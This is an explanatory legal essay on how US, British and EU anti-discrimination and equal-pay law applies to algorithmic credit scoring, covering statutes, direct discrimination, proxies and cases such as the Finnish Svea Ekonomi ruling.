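# How equal-pay and anti-discrimination law applies to algorithmic decisions, with credit as the main case

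## The statutes, what each covers, and how a lender's model decides

Anti-discrimination law forbids employers, landlords, lenders and other service providers to treat people worse because of a trait such as race, sex or age. Such a trait is called a protected characteristic, or a "prohibited basis" in American credit law. Equal pay law is narrower and requires an employer to pay men and women alike for the same work or for work of equal value. Legislatures wrote most of these rules with prejudiced managers or unequal pay scales in mind. Courts and regulators now have to apply them to statistical models that rank job candidates, set pay, and grant or refuse loans.

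Credit has the longest record of anti-discrimination law being applied to algorithmic decisions. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in American finance. They note that US lenders have had a legal duty not to discriminate for nearly 50 years and have relied on algorithmic systems for the vast majority of that time.

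Suppose a woman applies online for a loan, the lender's model rejects her application, and she suspects that her sex counted against her. The law that applies depends on where she lives and what kind of loan she wanted. Two of the best-known statutes in the field do not apply to the refusal.

Under most of the other statutes, a complaint will take one of two forms. Direct discrimination, a UK and EU term, means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, whatever the motive. The nearest US concept is disparate treatment, which centres on intent or on open use of the characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that, without justification, puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The US counterpart is disparate impact, which credit lawyers also call the "effects test".

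### Two famous laws that stop at the workplace

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers only employment, so it applies when a bank hires a loan officer but not when it turns down a borrower. According to *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, the text published by the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the statute binds employment agencies, unions, and employers with fifteen or more employees. It prohibits discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin in hiring, dismissal, pay and other terms of employment.

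The European Equal Pay Directive of 1975 (75/117/EEC) is narrower still. The EU later folded it into a wider directive on sex equality at work, 2006/54/EC, known as the "recast" directive. SDU's *Equal pay for work of equal value* (2026), a set of lecture slides from the University of Southern Denmark, quotes Article 4 of the recast directive, which requires member states to eliminate direct and indirect sex discrimination in "all aspects and conditions of remuneration". A 2023 directive on pay transparency adds duties for employers. These equal pay rules concern what a worker receives from an employer in connection with the job. The EU's Court of Justice reads "pay" broadly and has included concessionary rail fares, so the rules probably cover a bank's discounted loans to its own staff, but they hardly reach lending beyond that.

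These laws still matter to the refused applicant because the concepts that courts developed under them entered credit law through other statutes. Disparate impact began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a Title VII case the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. In Europe, the directives on services define direct and indirect discrimination in much the same words as the directives on work.

### The laws that do cover a loan

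In the United States the main statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Congress first wrote it with people like the applicant in the example in mind, and as enacted in 1974 it prohibited credit discrimination only on the basis of sex or marital status. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), Congress re-enacted the statute in 1976 and added race, color, religion, national origin and age. It also added two grounds that have no close parallel in Title VII: that some of the applicant's income comes from public assistance, and that the applicant has in good faith exercised a right under federal consumer credit law. The CFPB, a federal agency, has been in charge of Regulation B, the detailed rules under ECOA, since 2011. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the first version of those rules.

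The CFPB's commentary on Regulation B applies ECOA to both commercial and personal credit, and to "all methods of credit evaluation", whether they rely on a person's judgement or a scoring system. A model's decision is therefore covered even if no human took part in it. The CFPB's overview page for the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, lists standards of creditworthiness, denial, servicing, collection and the withdrawal of credit among the things it covers. The definition of a creditor in the Department of Justice's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* includes anyone who regularly extends or arranges credit, and anyone who later acquires the loan and takes part in the credit decision. As Black and colleagues describe the regime, it does not cover a company that only sells credit scores to lenders.

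If the loan is for a home, the Fair Housing Act of 1968 also applies. Its list of protected characteristics includes disability and familial status (essentially, having children in the household) but not age or marital status. According to Black and colleagues, ECOA and the Fair Housing Act are the only two of the four federal fair lending laws that prohibit lenders from discriminating; the other two deal with mortgage data and with service to poorer neighbourhoods. Lenders have long had to watch for both forms of discrimination under both Acts, but a 2026 amendment to Regulation B states that ECOA does not cover disparate impact. Civil rights groups have challenged the amendment in court, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

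American credit law also differs from Title VII in who looks for violations. The EEOC mostly waits for a worker to complain, while bank regulators can examine a lender's practices even when they don't suspect a violation. Black and colleagues found that these examinations were the main reason for compliance work, and everyone they interviewed at a covered institution described a designated fair lending unit. A regulator's power to examine lenders without a complaint may help applicants more than a right to sue, because an applicant will probably never learn how the model treated other people.

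Britain covers employment, equal pay and services in a single statute, the Equality Act 2010, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland but mostly not in Northern Ireland. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, describe it as imposing duties on government, employers, landlords and providers of goods and services, the last of which include lenders. The Act has nine protected characteristics: sex, race, age, disability, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. The part of the Act on services leaves out marriage and civil partnership, so British credit law lacks protection for marital status, which Congress made a founding ground of ECOA alongside sex.

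The European Union spreads these protections across several directives. Directive 2000/43 forbids discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin in services available to the public, and Directive 2004/113 does the same for sex. Credit is a service under both. Directive 2000/78, which covers age, disability, religion and sexual orientation, applies only to employment, so for years EU law did not protect someone a lender turned down for being 70.

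That gap has recently become much smaller. A new consumer credit directive, 2023/2225, took effect on 20 November 2026 (Πιτσιλλούδης, *Κανόνες της ΕΕ ενισχύουν την προστασία των καταναλωτών στις πιστώσεις*, Cyprus News Agency, 2026). Article 6 requires member states to ensure that the conditions for getting credit do not discriminate against consumers legally resident in the Union on grounds of nationality, place of residence, or anything referred to in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights (LawPlayer, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 6*). Article 21's long list includes age and disability. But the directive does not apply to credit secured by a mortgage (Article 2, in LawPlayer, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) or help business borrowers. It also works through national legislation, which can be late. In October 2026, Brussels gave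 Spain two months to adapt its consumer credit rules (Qué!, *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos*, 2026).

| Jurisdiction | Statute | Characteristics covered in credit | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | ECOA (all credit) | Race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, public assistance income, exercise of consumer credit rights | Does not name disability |
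| United States | Fair Housing Act (home loans) | Race, color, religion, national origin, sex, disability, familial status | Age, marital status |
| Great Britain | Equality Act 2010 | Disability, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, sexual orientation; age in part | Marriage and civil partnership; most uses of age |
| European Union | Directive 2000/43 | Racial or ethnic origin | All others |
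| European Union | Directive 2004/113 | Sex | All others |
| European Union | Directive 2023/2225 (consumer credit) | Nationality, residence, and the Charter grounds, which include age, disability, religion and sexual orientation | Mortgages, business credit |

A statute can list a characteristic as protected and still let lenders consider it, and age is the clearest case. ECOA lists age, but Regulation B lets a scoring system consider it if the system is "demonstrably and statistically sound", according to the trade site BankersOnline. The Equality Act also lists age but exempts financial services from its age rule, provided that any risk assessment that considers age uses relevant information from a source on which it is reasonable to rely. The new EU directive allows different conditions of access to credit where "objective criteria" justify them. It is too early to know how broadly courts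 will read that phrase.

Many decisions that look unfair are not based on a protected characteristic. Sargeant and Magnusson give the example of a model that rejects a loan application because the applicant uses an Android phone and not an iPhone. The phone may correlate with income but reveal little about whether this person will repay. They conclude that the rejection would be lawful in the UK, because spending habits, income and poverty are not protected characteristics. That seems right for a claim based on poverty itself, but if Android users belonged disproportionately to one ethnic group, the same rule could support a claim of indirect discrimination by race. EU law may now differ even on claims based on poverty, because Article 21 of the Charter mentions "property" and "social origin". Since every lender looks at what an applicant owns and earns, lenders would then have to rely heavily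 on the exception for objective criteria.

### How a scoring model reaches its answer

The Federal Reserve's version of Regulation B (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014) defines a credit scoring system as one that "evaluates an applicant's creditworthiness mechanically" from key attributes of the applicant and aspects of the transaction. The technology has changed since regulators first wrote such definitions, but scoring systems still have the same parts.

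A lender starts with past loans, perhaps tens of thousands of them. For each loan, it has a record of what it knew about the borrower on the day of the application and a record of what happened afterwards. The first supplies the inputs, such as income, existing debts, missed payments and years in the current job. The second supplies the outcome to predict, which someone has to define. "Default" might mean that the borrower never repaid, or that the borrower fell three months behind at some point in the first two years, and different people will count as having defaulted under each definition.

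A statistical procedure then searches the past loans for the pattern that best connects inputs to outcome. In a traditional scorecard, the pattern is a list of points, with some added for a steady job and some subtracted for each missed payment. A machine learning model can find more complex patterns, in which a missed payment matters a lot for one kind of borrower and hardly at all for another. Either way, the lender enters a new applicant's details and gets an estimate of the probability that she will default. Lenders often rescale this number so that a higher score means a safer borrower.

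The estimate is not yet a decision. For that the lender needs a cut-off. Sargeant and Magnusson describe this step with standard decision theory: the lender chooses the action with the highest expected value, given the predicted probabilities. With only two actions and two outcomes, this reduces to a single threshold. Write p for the estimated probability of default, and suppose that the lender earns 1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 9,000 on one that goes bad. Lending is worthwhile when

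(1 − p) × 1,000 > p × 9,000,

which holds when p is below 0.10. An applicant at 8% gets the loan and an applicant at 12% does not, even though, if the estimate is right, 88 of every 100 people with the second applicant's details would have repaid. A refusal is therefore a statement about the record of people who resemble her on the chosen inputs. It is not a finding that she herself would default. The cut-off also moves with the lender's costs and its appetite for risk, so the same score can mean approval at one bank and refusal at another.

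The true probability is unknown, and Sargeant and Magnusson stress that the model's estimate of it suffers from limited samples, wrongly recorded outcomes and mistaken assumptions about the shape of the pattern. A lender also knows the outcome only for the people to whom it lent. If its loan officers used to turn away women with modest incomes, the records contain few such women, and the model has little data for assessing the next one who applies. *Automated management, digital discrimination, and the Equality Act 2010* (Atkinson, 2020) gives a workplace example, in which a promotion tool that learns from an overwhelmingly white and male senior management team is likely to favour white men. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if race and sex are absent from the inputs.

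### An invented lender

To illustrate the legal tests, suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from men and 1,000 from women, and assesses them all with the same model and cut-off. The model does not use sex as an input, but it gives income heavy weight. In the high-income band, 75% of applicants clear the cut-off, compared with 25% in the low-income band. Within each band, the rates are the same for men and women.

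| Income band | Men applying | Men approved | Women applying | Women approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 525 | 400 | 300 |
| Low | 300 | 75 | 600 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 450 |

The lender approves 600 men and 450 women, and refuses 400 men and 550 women.

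## Direct discrimination: when a model treats someone worse because of a protected characteristic

The 550 women the invented lender refused would struggle to show direct discrimination. The lender approves men and women at the same rate within each income band, so a man with the same income would probably have been refused too.

That changes if the lender adds sex to the inputs. Suppose its records show that 11% of men and 9% of women with a certain income and payment history default. If the lender refuses applicants whose predicted risk of default is above 10%, it approves every woman with that profile and refuses every man. Each of those men has a claim for direct discrimination, and in Britain the lender would have almost no defence, even if its figures are right.

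In Britain, section 13 of the Equality Act 2010 defines direct discrimination by comparing how the defendant treats the claimant with how the defendant treats or would treat others. The words "would treat" allow the claimant to use a hypothetical person as the comparison, as long as there is no material difference between their circumstances. The refused man can therefore compare himself with a hypothetical woman who has the same income and payment history.

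The EU directives on services use almost the same definition. Haipola (2019), in *Regulating the Black Box*, gives the example of a bank that breaches the 2004 directive by offering men and women different loan terms solely because of their sex. Direct discrimination under EU law does not require an identified victim. In *Feryn* (2008), the Court of Justice held that an employer discriminated directly by publicly declaring that it would not recruit people of a certain ethnic origin, although no rejected applicant had come forward. Haipola infers that someone could also challenge a discriminatory model without an identified victim, though national law decides who may bring such a case.

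In the decision theory Sargeant and Magnusson set out, sex can affect a lender's decision through the prediction or the cut-off. In the example, it changes the predicted probability of default, which economists call statistical discrimination. A lender could also predict without regard to sex, then approve men with a predicted probability of default below 10% but women only below 8%. If prejudice explains the stricter cut-off, economists call it taste-based discrimination. Both kinds are direct discrimination under section 13.

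The result is the same under American law when a lender uses the characteristic openly. Regulation B, with listed exceptions, forbids creditors to consider a prohibited basis in any system for evaluating creditworthiness, so a model with sex as an input is unlawful whatever the lender intended. If the characteristic is not an input, a claimant alleging disparate treatment generally has to prove intent, usually from circumstantial evidence. A British claimant has to prove only that the characteristic was the reason for the treatment.

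Sargeant and Magnusson draw a second contrast, that a "legitimate, non-discriminatory justification" can excuse disparate treatment in the US. This seems to overstate the gap. In the usual American lawsuit, the defendant offers another reason for the decision, such as a poor payment record. The defendant is denying that sex was the reason, which a British lender can also do. An American employer that openly classifies by sex has only a narrow exception, for jobs that require one sex, and there is no exception for race. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker had barred fertile women from work with lead to protect unborn children. The Supreme Court held that the good motive did not make the policy neutral. The two systems differ most when a model does not explicitly use the characteristic.

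### A good motive does not help

In 1985 Mr and Mrs James, both aged 61, went to a swimming pool run by Eastleigh Borough Council. The council let people swim free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so Mrs James got in free and her husband paid 75 pence. The council wanted to help people living on pensions, and nobody suggested that it was hostile to men.

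The House of Lords held in 1990, by three to two, that the council's rule was direct discrimination. The rule did not mention sex, but it relied on an age limit that differed for men and women. The majority asked whether the council would have treated Mr James better but for his sex. It would have, so its reason for choosing the rule made no difference.

The Supreme Court went further in *R (E) v Governing Body of JFS* (2009). JFS, a state-funded Jewish school in London, had more applicants than places and gave priority to children whom the Office of the Chief Rabbi recognised as Jewish. Recognition depended largely on whether the mother was Jewish by descent or by an Orthodox conversion. The school turned away a boy whose mother had converted in a non-Orthodox synagogue. The school's reasons were sincerely religious, but five of the nine justices held that a test of descent was a test of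 ethnic origin and that the school had discriminated directly. Lady Hale wrote that, however benign the motives, "the law admits of no defence". Lord Phillips accepted that favouring a minority could be justified in some cases, but held that it would still be discrimination against everyone outside that minority.

Two of the other justices thought the school had discriminated only indirectly, and two thought it had not broken the law. All nine had the same facts and accepted that the school had acted in good faith, so their disagreement suggests that the line between direct and indirect discrimination is hard to draw even without a statistical model.

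A person can also discriminate directly without being aware of their motive. Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, cites *JFS* for the point that a worker can bring a direct discrimination claim over a manager's implicit bias. She notes that the EU's Court of Justice has not recognised this as explicitly.

British law treats a lender the same whether it scores men lower because it dislikes them or because its data scientists found that sex improved the forecast.

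### An accurate average is no excuse

The lender in the example might reply that its forecast is correct. The US Supreme Court considered this argument in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department's pension plan paid retired men and women of the same age, seniority and salary the same monthly benefit. Because women live longer on average and so cost the plan more, the department required them to contribute 14.84% more than men, which reduced their take-home pay.

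The Court accepted the statistics and still found a violation of Title VII. The statute protects individuals, and the many women who die younger than the average man had paid for years of pension they would never draw. The Court wrote that "even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" for disqualifying an individual whom it does not fit. It asked whether the department would have treated the person differently but for her sex, the test the House of Lords used for Mr James twelve years later.

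The example shows the cost of this rule. If the lender gains 1,000 on a good loan and loses 9,000 on a bad one, it loses 100 on the average loan to a man with this profile (0.89 × 1,000 − 0.11 × 9,000) and earns 100 on the average loan to a woman with the same profile. If equal numbers of men and women apply and the lender ignores sex, the predicted probability is 10% for everyone and the lender breaks even. It might then lend to everyone, so that the women subsidise the men, or to no one, so that the women lose loans they would otherwise have got. In *Manhart*, the Court acknowledged the subsidy but replied that better risks always subsidise worse ones in insurance. A lender can avoid some of the cost by finding information about individuals that separates the men who will repay from those who won't.

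*Manhart* bound only employers, and the Court said its ruling did not reach insurance sold on the open market. The equivalent European case was about insurers. The 2004 directive on sex equality in services required equal premiums and benefits for men and women, but Article 5(2) let member states permit differences where sex was a determining factor in the risk and accurate actuarial data supported them. A Belgian consumer association, Test-Achats, and two individuals challenged the Belgian law that used this exception. In 2011 the Court of Justice (C-236/09) declared Article 5(2) invalid from 21 December 2012.

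Haipola takes the case to mean that statistical differences between groups do not justify discrimination by automated models either. That is a fair reading of the outcome, but the Court's reasoning was narrower. The EU legislature had chosen equal premiums as the rule, and the Court held that an exception with no end date worked against that aim. It did not hold that sex is irrelevant to risk. The ruling is strong authority against pricing insurance by sex, and it probably rules out a sex input in a credit model too. It is much weaker authority on age, which EU and national legislators often let firms consider.

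American courts have not always rejected the use of accurate group averages. Haipola discusses *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which a convicted man objected that COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, took his gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the tool's use in sentencing, partly because men do reoffend more often on average. But Loomis had claimed only a violation of due process, not unequal treatment, so the case does not contradict *Manhart*.

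### The exceptions, above all age

The Equality Act contains exceptions, and the important one for lenders concerns age. Even outside financial services, direct age discrimination is lawful if the defendant can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Section 13 allows this defence only for age.

Lenders don't have to meet even that standard. The exemption for financial services, in Schedule 3 of the Act as amended in 2012, expressly includes credit, and its only condition is that risk assessments use reliable information. The government's explanatory memorandum, which Sargeant and Magnusson quote, calls age a "key risk factor" associated with, among other things, the ability to repay a loan.

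A British lender can therefore use age in its model, or set an upper age limit for a mortgage, without showing that this is proportionate or that no milder rule would work. Its own repayment records would probably count as a reasonable source if they are recent and cover enough borrowers. A score bought from another company might not if the weight it gives to age is undocumented. American law is stricter on age. Under Regulation B, even a statistically sound scoring system may not count age against an applicant who is 62 or older.

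Sargeant and Magnusson also mention an exception for insurance decisions that involve sex, gender reassignment, pregnancy, marriage or civil partnership, if the decisions are reasonable and based on reliable actuarial data. The exception is in the schedule on work and concerns insurance and similar benefits that employers provide, so a lender could not use it to defend using sex as an input to a credit model.

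### The Finnish credit scorer

In July 2015 a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties, living in a sparsely populated rural area, tried to buy building materials online on credit. The lender, Svea Ekonomi AB, turned him down. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company first told him that it did not have to give reasons, then said it had relied on a credit rating from a scoring service and admitted that such ratings might seem unfair to an applicant. He went to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year, failed to broker a settlement and took the case to Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal.

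The man had no payment defaults, either in the lender's own records or in the credit data file. Svea Ekonomi had not asked about his income, so it relied only on a score based on his age, sex, first language and where he lived. The scoring system awarded each group points according to the percentage of its members with a poor credit history. Men got fewer points than women because more of them default. Finnish speakers got fewer than Swedish speakers, and according to the Ombudsman's petition, which Haipola summarises, speakers of other languages got the fewest. With everything else the same, a woman or a Swedish-speaking man would have met the lender's criteria.

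Accounts of the case differ on some details. Sargeant and Magnusson at one point list race among the inputs and leave out sex. This is probably a slip, because their own discussion of the ruling lists sex instead of race, as do Haipola, AlgorithmWatch and *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021), a summary from Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. Sargeant and Magnusson also describe the score as internal to the lender, while AlgorithmWatch attributes it to an outside provider.

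The tribunal found direct discrimination on several grounds. Its ruling is dated 21 March 2018 in the European Data Protection Board's notice *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*. The lender had relied on section 11 of the Finnish Non-Discrimination Act, which excuses different treatment that is based on legislation, has an acceptable objective and is proportionate. The tribunal agreed that lending is a business run for profit, and that checking creditworthiness has a basis in law and an acceptable objective. It rejected the defence because the treatment was not proportionate. The lender had ignored the man's own finances and used other people's payment records instead. It could properly have considered his income, spending, debts, assets, guarantees and type of employment.

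As Sargeant and Magnusson report the decision, the tribunal rejected the four inputs the lender used for different reasons. EU law prohibits the use of sex as an actuarial factor in financial services, so it did not matter that women defaulted less often. For place of residence, the lender had not shown that general data about an area proved anything about one resident's ability to repay. The use of age had no adequate basis in this case, but the tribunal accepted that age might be a legitimate input for young people with little credit history. The use of first language led in practice to "segregation on ethnic lines", a phrase that Sargeant and Magnusson attribute to the tribunal and Haipola attributes to the Ombudsman's petition.

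The tribunal prohibited Svea Ekonomi from continuing the practice and set a conditional fine of 100,000 euros. According to Equinet, the fine was payable if the company did not change its policy within six months. The Ombudsman, Kirsi Pimiä, said in a statement published by Equinet that other creditors were known to use similar scoring and that the case showed that anybody can suffer discrimination. In its defence, the company told MTV Uutiset, a Finnish news outlet, that such scoring systems were very common. The company announced an appeal but never filed one, and the decision is final.

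Sargeant and Magnusson use the case to illustrate British law because the Finnish statute resembles the Equality Act. But the two differ on direct discrimination in ways that would have changed much of the reasoning. A British court would not have considered whether using sex as an input was proportionate, because section 13 offers no such defence for sex discrimination. Using sex would have been unlawful even if the lender had also examined the man's income, as long as a woman with the same finances would have got the credit. The use of age would probably have fallen under the financial services exception if the data were sound. Language and residence are not protected characteristics in Britain, so a claimant would have had to connect them to race and, in most cases, argue indirect discrimination. The Finnish Act lists language and has an open category of "other personal characteristics".

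Taken literally, the tribunal's objection to judging a person by the behaviour of others would apply to every scoring model, even one that considers only income and debts. AlgorithmWatch reads the ruling more narrowly, as allowing a lender to calculate a group-based score but not to refuse credit solely because of it. On that reading, the ruling mainly requires lenders to consider information about the applicant's own finances, which seems workable.

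Haipola also finds a problem with the Ombudsman's suggested remedy, under which lenders would need to examine an applicant's finances individually only when the automatic score is too low. A woman with a low income could then get credit based on her group's average, while a man with the same income would face an individual check and so still be worse off because of his sex.

### How much algorithmic bias is direct?

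Someone at the Finnish scoring service had decided to award points by sex and language. A model can also arrive at such a rule from its data. Haipola reproduces a hypothetical example by the computer scientist Indrė Žliobaitė, in which a firm wants to set pay at 1,000 plus 100 for each year of experience, but has in fact been paying workers of one ethnic group 500 less. A model fitted to its past salaries gives

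salary = 1,000 + 100x − 500y,

where x is years of experience and y is 1 for members of the underpaid group and 0 for everyone else. Of two new workers with five years' experience, the model would pay one 1,500 and the other 1,000. This is direct discrimination, although nobody chose the figure of −500.

If the firm removes ethnicity and fits a straight line to the same ten salaries, the formula becomes roughly 683 + 115x. Both workers now get about 1,260, and the direct discrimination is gone. The underpaid group averages 4 years of experience in the data and the other group 5.2, so their average predicted salaries still differ by about 140. A claim about that difference would normally be for indirect discrimination.

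Most writing on algorithmic bias focuses on cases like the second formula. Sargeant and Magnusson attribute the assumption that direct discrimination is "likely to be less important" to the dominance of American legal analysis. *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022), by Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth, disputes that assumption. It accepts that indirect discrimination has an important role, but argues that British law already treats some common forms of algorithmic bias as direct discrimination. Sargeant and Magnusson quote its claim that direct discrimination is "significantly wider than" disparate treatment.

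Their argument builds on the British cases. A court can find direct discrimination in the criterion itself, as it did with pension age in *James*. That reasoning covers a model that relies on an exact stand-in for a protected characteristic. A court can also find direct discrimination in the conscious or unconscious thinking of the people involved, and human judgements enter a model through the examples and labels its developers give it.

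Whether discrimination is classed as direct or indirect can decide a case, because a defendant can justify indirect discrimination. According to Kelly-Lyth, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker thinks a model with significant predictive accuracy will often pass the justification test, since no human method is likely to be as effective. She disputes this, but if Hacker is right, many biased models would be lawful unless the claimant can show direct discrimination.

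*Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Campbell and Smith, 2022) supports the narrower view. Campbell and Smith argue that direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person adversely and regards that person's protected characteristic as a factor in favour of doing so. They reject the views that direct discrimination is simply the intentional kind or that it depends on whether a rule mentions the characteristic. A model does not regard anything as a reason, so one would have to look at the lender. The definition covers a lender that knowingly scores men lower, but not one that deploys a model with neutral inputs and perhaps does not know how they interact. Applicants to the second lender would have to claim indirect discrimination. The account is weak as a description of current British law because the House of Lords found direct discrimination in *James*, even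 though Eastleigh council regarded being a pensioner as a reason for free swimming and seems never to have regarded being a man as a reason for charging.

The argument from biased labels faces a more practical difficulty. In *CLFIS v Reynolds* (2015), a company ended an older consultant's contract, and she argued that the manager responsible had relied on reports from colleagues who were influenced by her age. The Court of Appeal held that an innocent decision-maker does not discriminate directly by relying on someone else's tainted information. The claimant has to bring her case over the tainted report instead. A lender whose model learned from the decisions of prejudiced loan officers could make the same argument, and a new applicant could not sue over the old decisions because they were about other people. A court might answer that a model has no mind that could be innocent and only passes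 on the loan officers' prejudice. But Kelly-Lyth herself later treats a similar case as indirect discrimination, which suggests caution. In her example, a woman is rejected by a hiring model that learned from promotion decisions made by possibly biased managers to prefer people who speak slowly and play certain sports.

A claimant may be able to prove direct discrimination even if nobody can follow the model's logic. Haipola warns that the claimant may then be unable to show that the protected characteristic caused the worse treatment. Sargeant and Magnusson reply that courts already infer reasons from human decisions, which can be more opaque. If sex is among the model's inputs, an expert with access can also run the model again with only the applicant's sex changed, which nobody can do with a loan officer.

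Adams-Prassl and his co-authors therefore seem right about the law, but their view of how often algorithms discriminate directly is harder to assess. Any lender that does what the Finnish scorer did risks a direct discrimination claim, and it cannot defend itself by justifying the treatment, whatever its motive and however good its data. When Sargeant and Magnusson wrote in 2025, no reported British judgment had examined a comparable system. Lenders that know the law leave sex and race out of their models, and most of the remaining disparities will resemble the one at the invented lender, where income explains the whole difference. Income is related to sex but far from equivalent to it, so a court would be very unlikely to treat having a low income as the same as being a woman.

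## Proxies: when a neutral input counts as the characteristic itself

Some inputs reveal much more about a person's sex than income does. Lawyers and computer scientists call an input a proxy if it carries information about a protected characteristic without naming it. A lender that deletes the sex column from its records will usually leave many proxies behind.

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the Adult dataset, an extract from the 1994 US census that researchers often use to test models. One column gives each person's relationship to the householder. All but one of the 19,716 people listed as "husband" are men, and all but three of the 2,331 listed as "wife" are women. Using these two labels, someone who deleted the sex column could still work out the sex of 45% of the 48,842 people in the dataset, with four mistakes.

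Weaker clues can together be strong evidence of a characteristic such as sex. Suppose half of all applicants are women, and one answer on the application form is three times as common among women as among men. That answer raises the probability that the applicant is a woman from 50% to 75%. If an applicant gives five such answers, independent of each other within each sex, the odds that the applicant is a woman are 3⁵ (243) to 1, a probability above 99%. If men and women default at different rates, any sufficiently accurate model of default will reproduce the difference, even if it doesn't infer anyone's sex as a separate step.

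British and EU courts treat a few proxies as equivalent to the characteristic itself, so using one of them is direct discrimination. Other proxies can support only a claim of indirect discrimination, unless the lender chose them because of the characteristic.

### Pregnancy, marriage and a cake

Elisabeth Dekker applied in 1981 to teach at a Dutch training centre for young adults, and told the selection committee that she was three months pregnant. The committee thought her the best candidate, but the centre turned her down because its insurer would not cover her absence. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the refusal was direct sex discrimination, because only women can be refused a job for being pregnant. The absence of male candidates did not change this.

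In *Maruko* (2008), a pension fund for German theatres paid survivors' pensions only to spouses, and refused one to Tadao Maruko, whose registered partner had died. Same-sex couples could not marry in Germany at the time. The Court held that the rule was direct discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation if German law put registered partners in a position comparable to that of spouses. Weerts and colleagues apply this to lending, where they say a credit model that uses marriage as an input discriminates directly if same-sex couples cannot marry. Once the law lets them marry, marriage is only correlated with sexual orientation and is no longer an exact proxy for it.

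The Court went further in *Hay* (2013). The French bank Crédit agricole gave employees extra leave and a bonus when they married. Frédéric Hay got neither when he entered a civil partnership, called a PACS, with another man. Opposite-sex couples could also choose a PACS, so the rule disadvantaged some heterosexual employees as well. The Court still found direct discrimination, because same-sex couples could not marry and so could never qualify for the benefits.

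British courts require a closer link. In *Lee v Ashers Baking Company Ltd and others* (2018), a Belfast bakery had refused to ice a cake with the words "Support Gay Marriage" for Gareth Lee, a gay customer. The lower courts found direct discrimination, and the trial judge reasoned that support for same-sex marriage was "indissociable" from sexual orientation. The UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the bakery would have refused the same cake to a heterosexual customer and people of every orientation support gay marriage. Lady Hale contrasted this with *James*, the swimming pool case, where there was an "exact correspondence" between pension age and sex.

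According to Weerts and colleagues, a criterion meets the British test only if everyone it disadvantages has the characteristic, though it need not disadvantage everyone who has it. The pension-age rule in *James* satisfies that condition only among people aged 60 to 64, because women under 60 also paid to swim. Within that age group, pension age matched sex exactly because Parliament had set different pension ages for men and women. The rule in *Hay* would fail the condition because it also disadvantaged heterosexual couples with a PACS.

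The Court of Justice has not said how closely a proxy must match a protected characteristic to count as the characteristic itself. Parviainen (2024), in *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment*, compares *Hay* with *Bedi* (2018), in which the Court found no inseparable link between disability and entitlement to an early pension, because people without a disability could also qualify. She also discusses two 2021 rulings on religious dress. A ban on all visible signs of belief at work was not direct discrimination, but a ban on large, conspicuous signs could be, because some religions require a head covering. This was possible even though the ban would also have affected someone wearing a large political badge. Kelly-Lyth cites earlier research on whether an overlap of 80% or 90% would be enough, but the Court has not set a figure.

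### The meters on the pylons

In 1999 and 2000 the electricity company CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria put the meters in a mostly Roma district of Dupnitsa on pylons, six to seven metres up. In other districts it put them at 1.7 metres, where customers could read them. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop in the mostly Roma district, believed that the company was overcharging her and had no way to check. The company said it had placed the meters so high because of tampering and illegal connections.

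Living or working in the district was not an exact proxy for being Roma. Other people lived there, Roma in other parts of town had ordinary meters, and Nikolova herself was not Roma. In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union still held that the practice would be direct discrimination if ethnic origin had "determined the decision" to impose it. The Bulgarian court could consider that the company did this only in districts known to be mainly Roma, that in other cases it had blamed Roma for most of the tampering, and that it had offered no evidence of the tampering, which it called common knowledge. If these facts raised a presumption of discrimination, the company would have to prove that its reasons had nothing to do with ethnicity.

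An imperfect proxy can therefore lead to a finding of direct discrimination if the defendant chose it for the wrong reason. It is less clear how large a part that reason must play. Legal Island's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria (Judgment) [2015]* notes that the Court also used a looser phrase, "for reasons relating to" ethnic origin, which resembles the wider wording in the EU definition of harassment. The Court's own advisers had found such cases hard to classify. In an earlier case about a similar practice, Advocate General Kokott had concluded that the practice was, on its face, indirect discrimination. McCrudden, in *The New Architecture of EU Equality Law after CHEZ*, asks whether the Court had changed the meaning of both concepts.

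The Bulgarian court never had to answer the question because the company agreed to lower the meters before judgment, according to Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity*.

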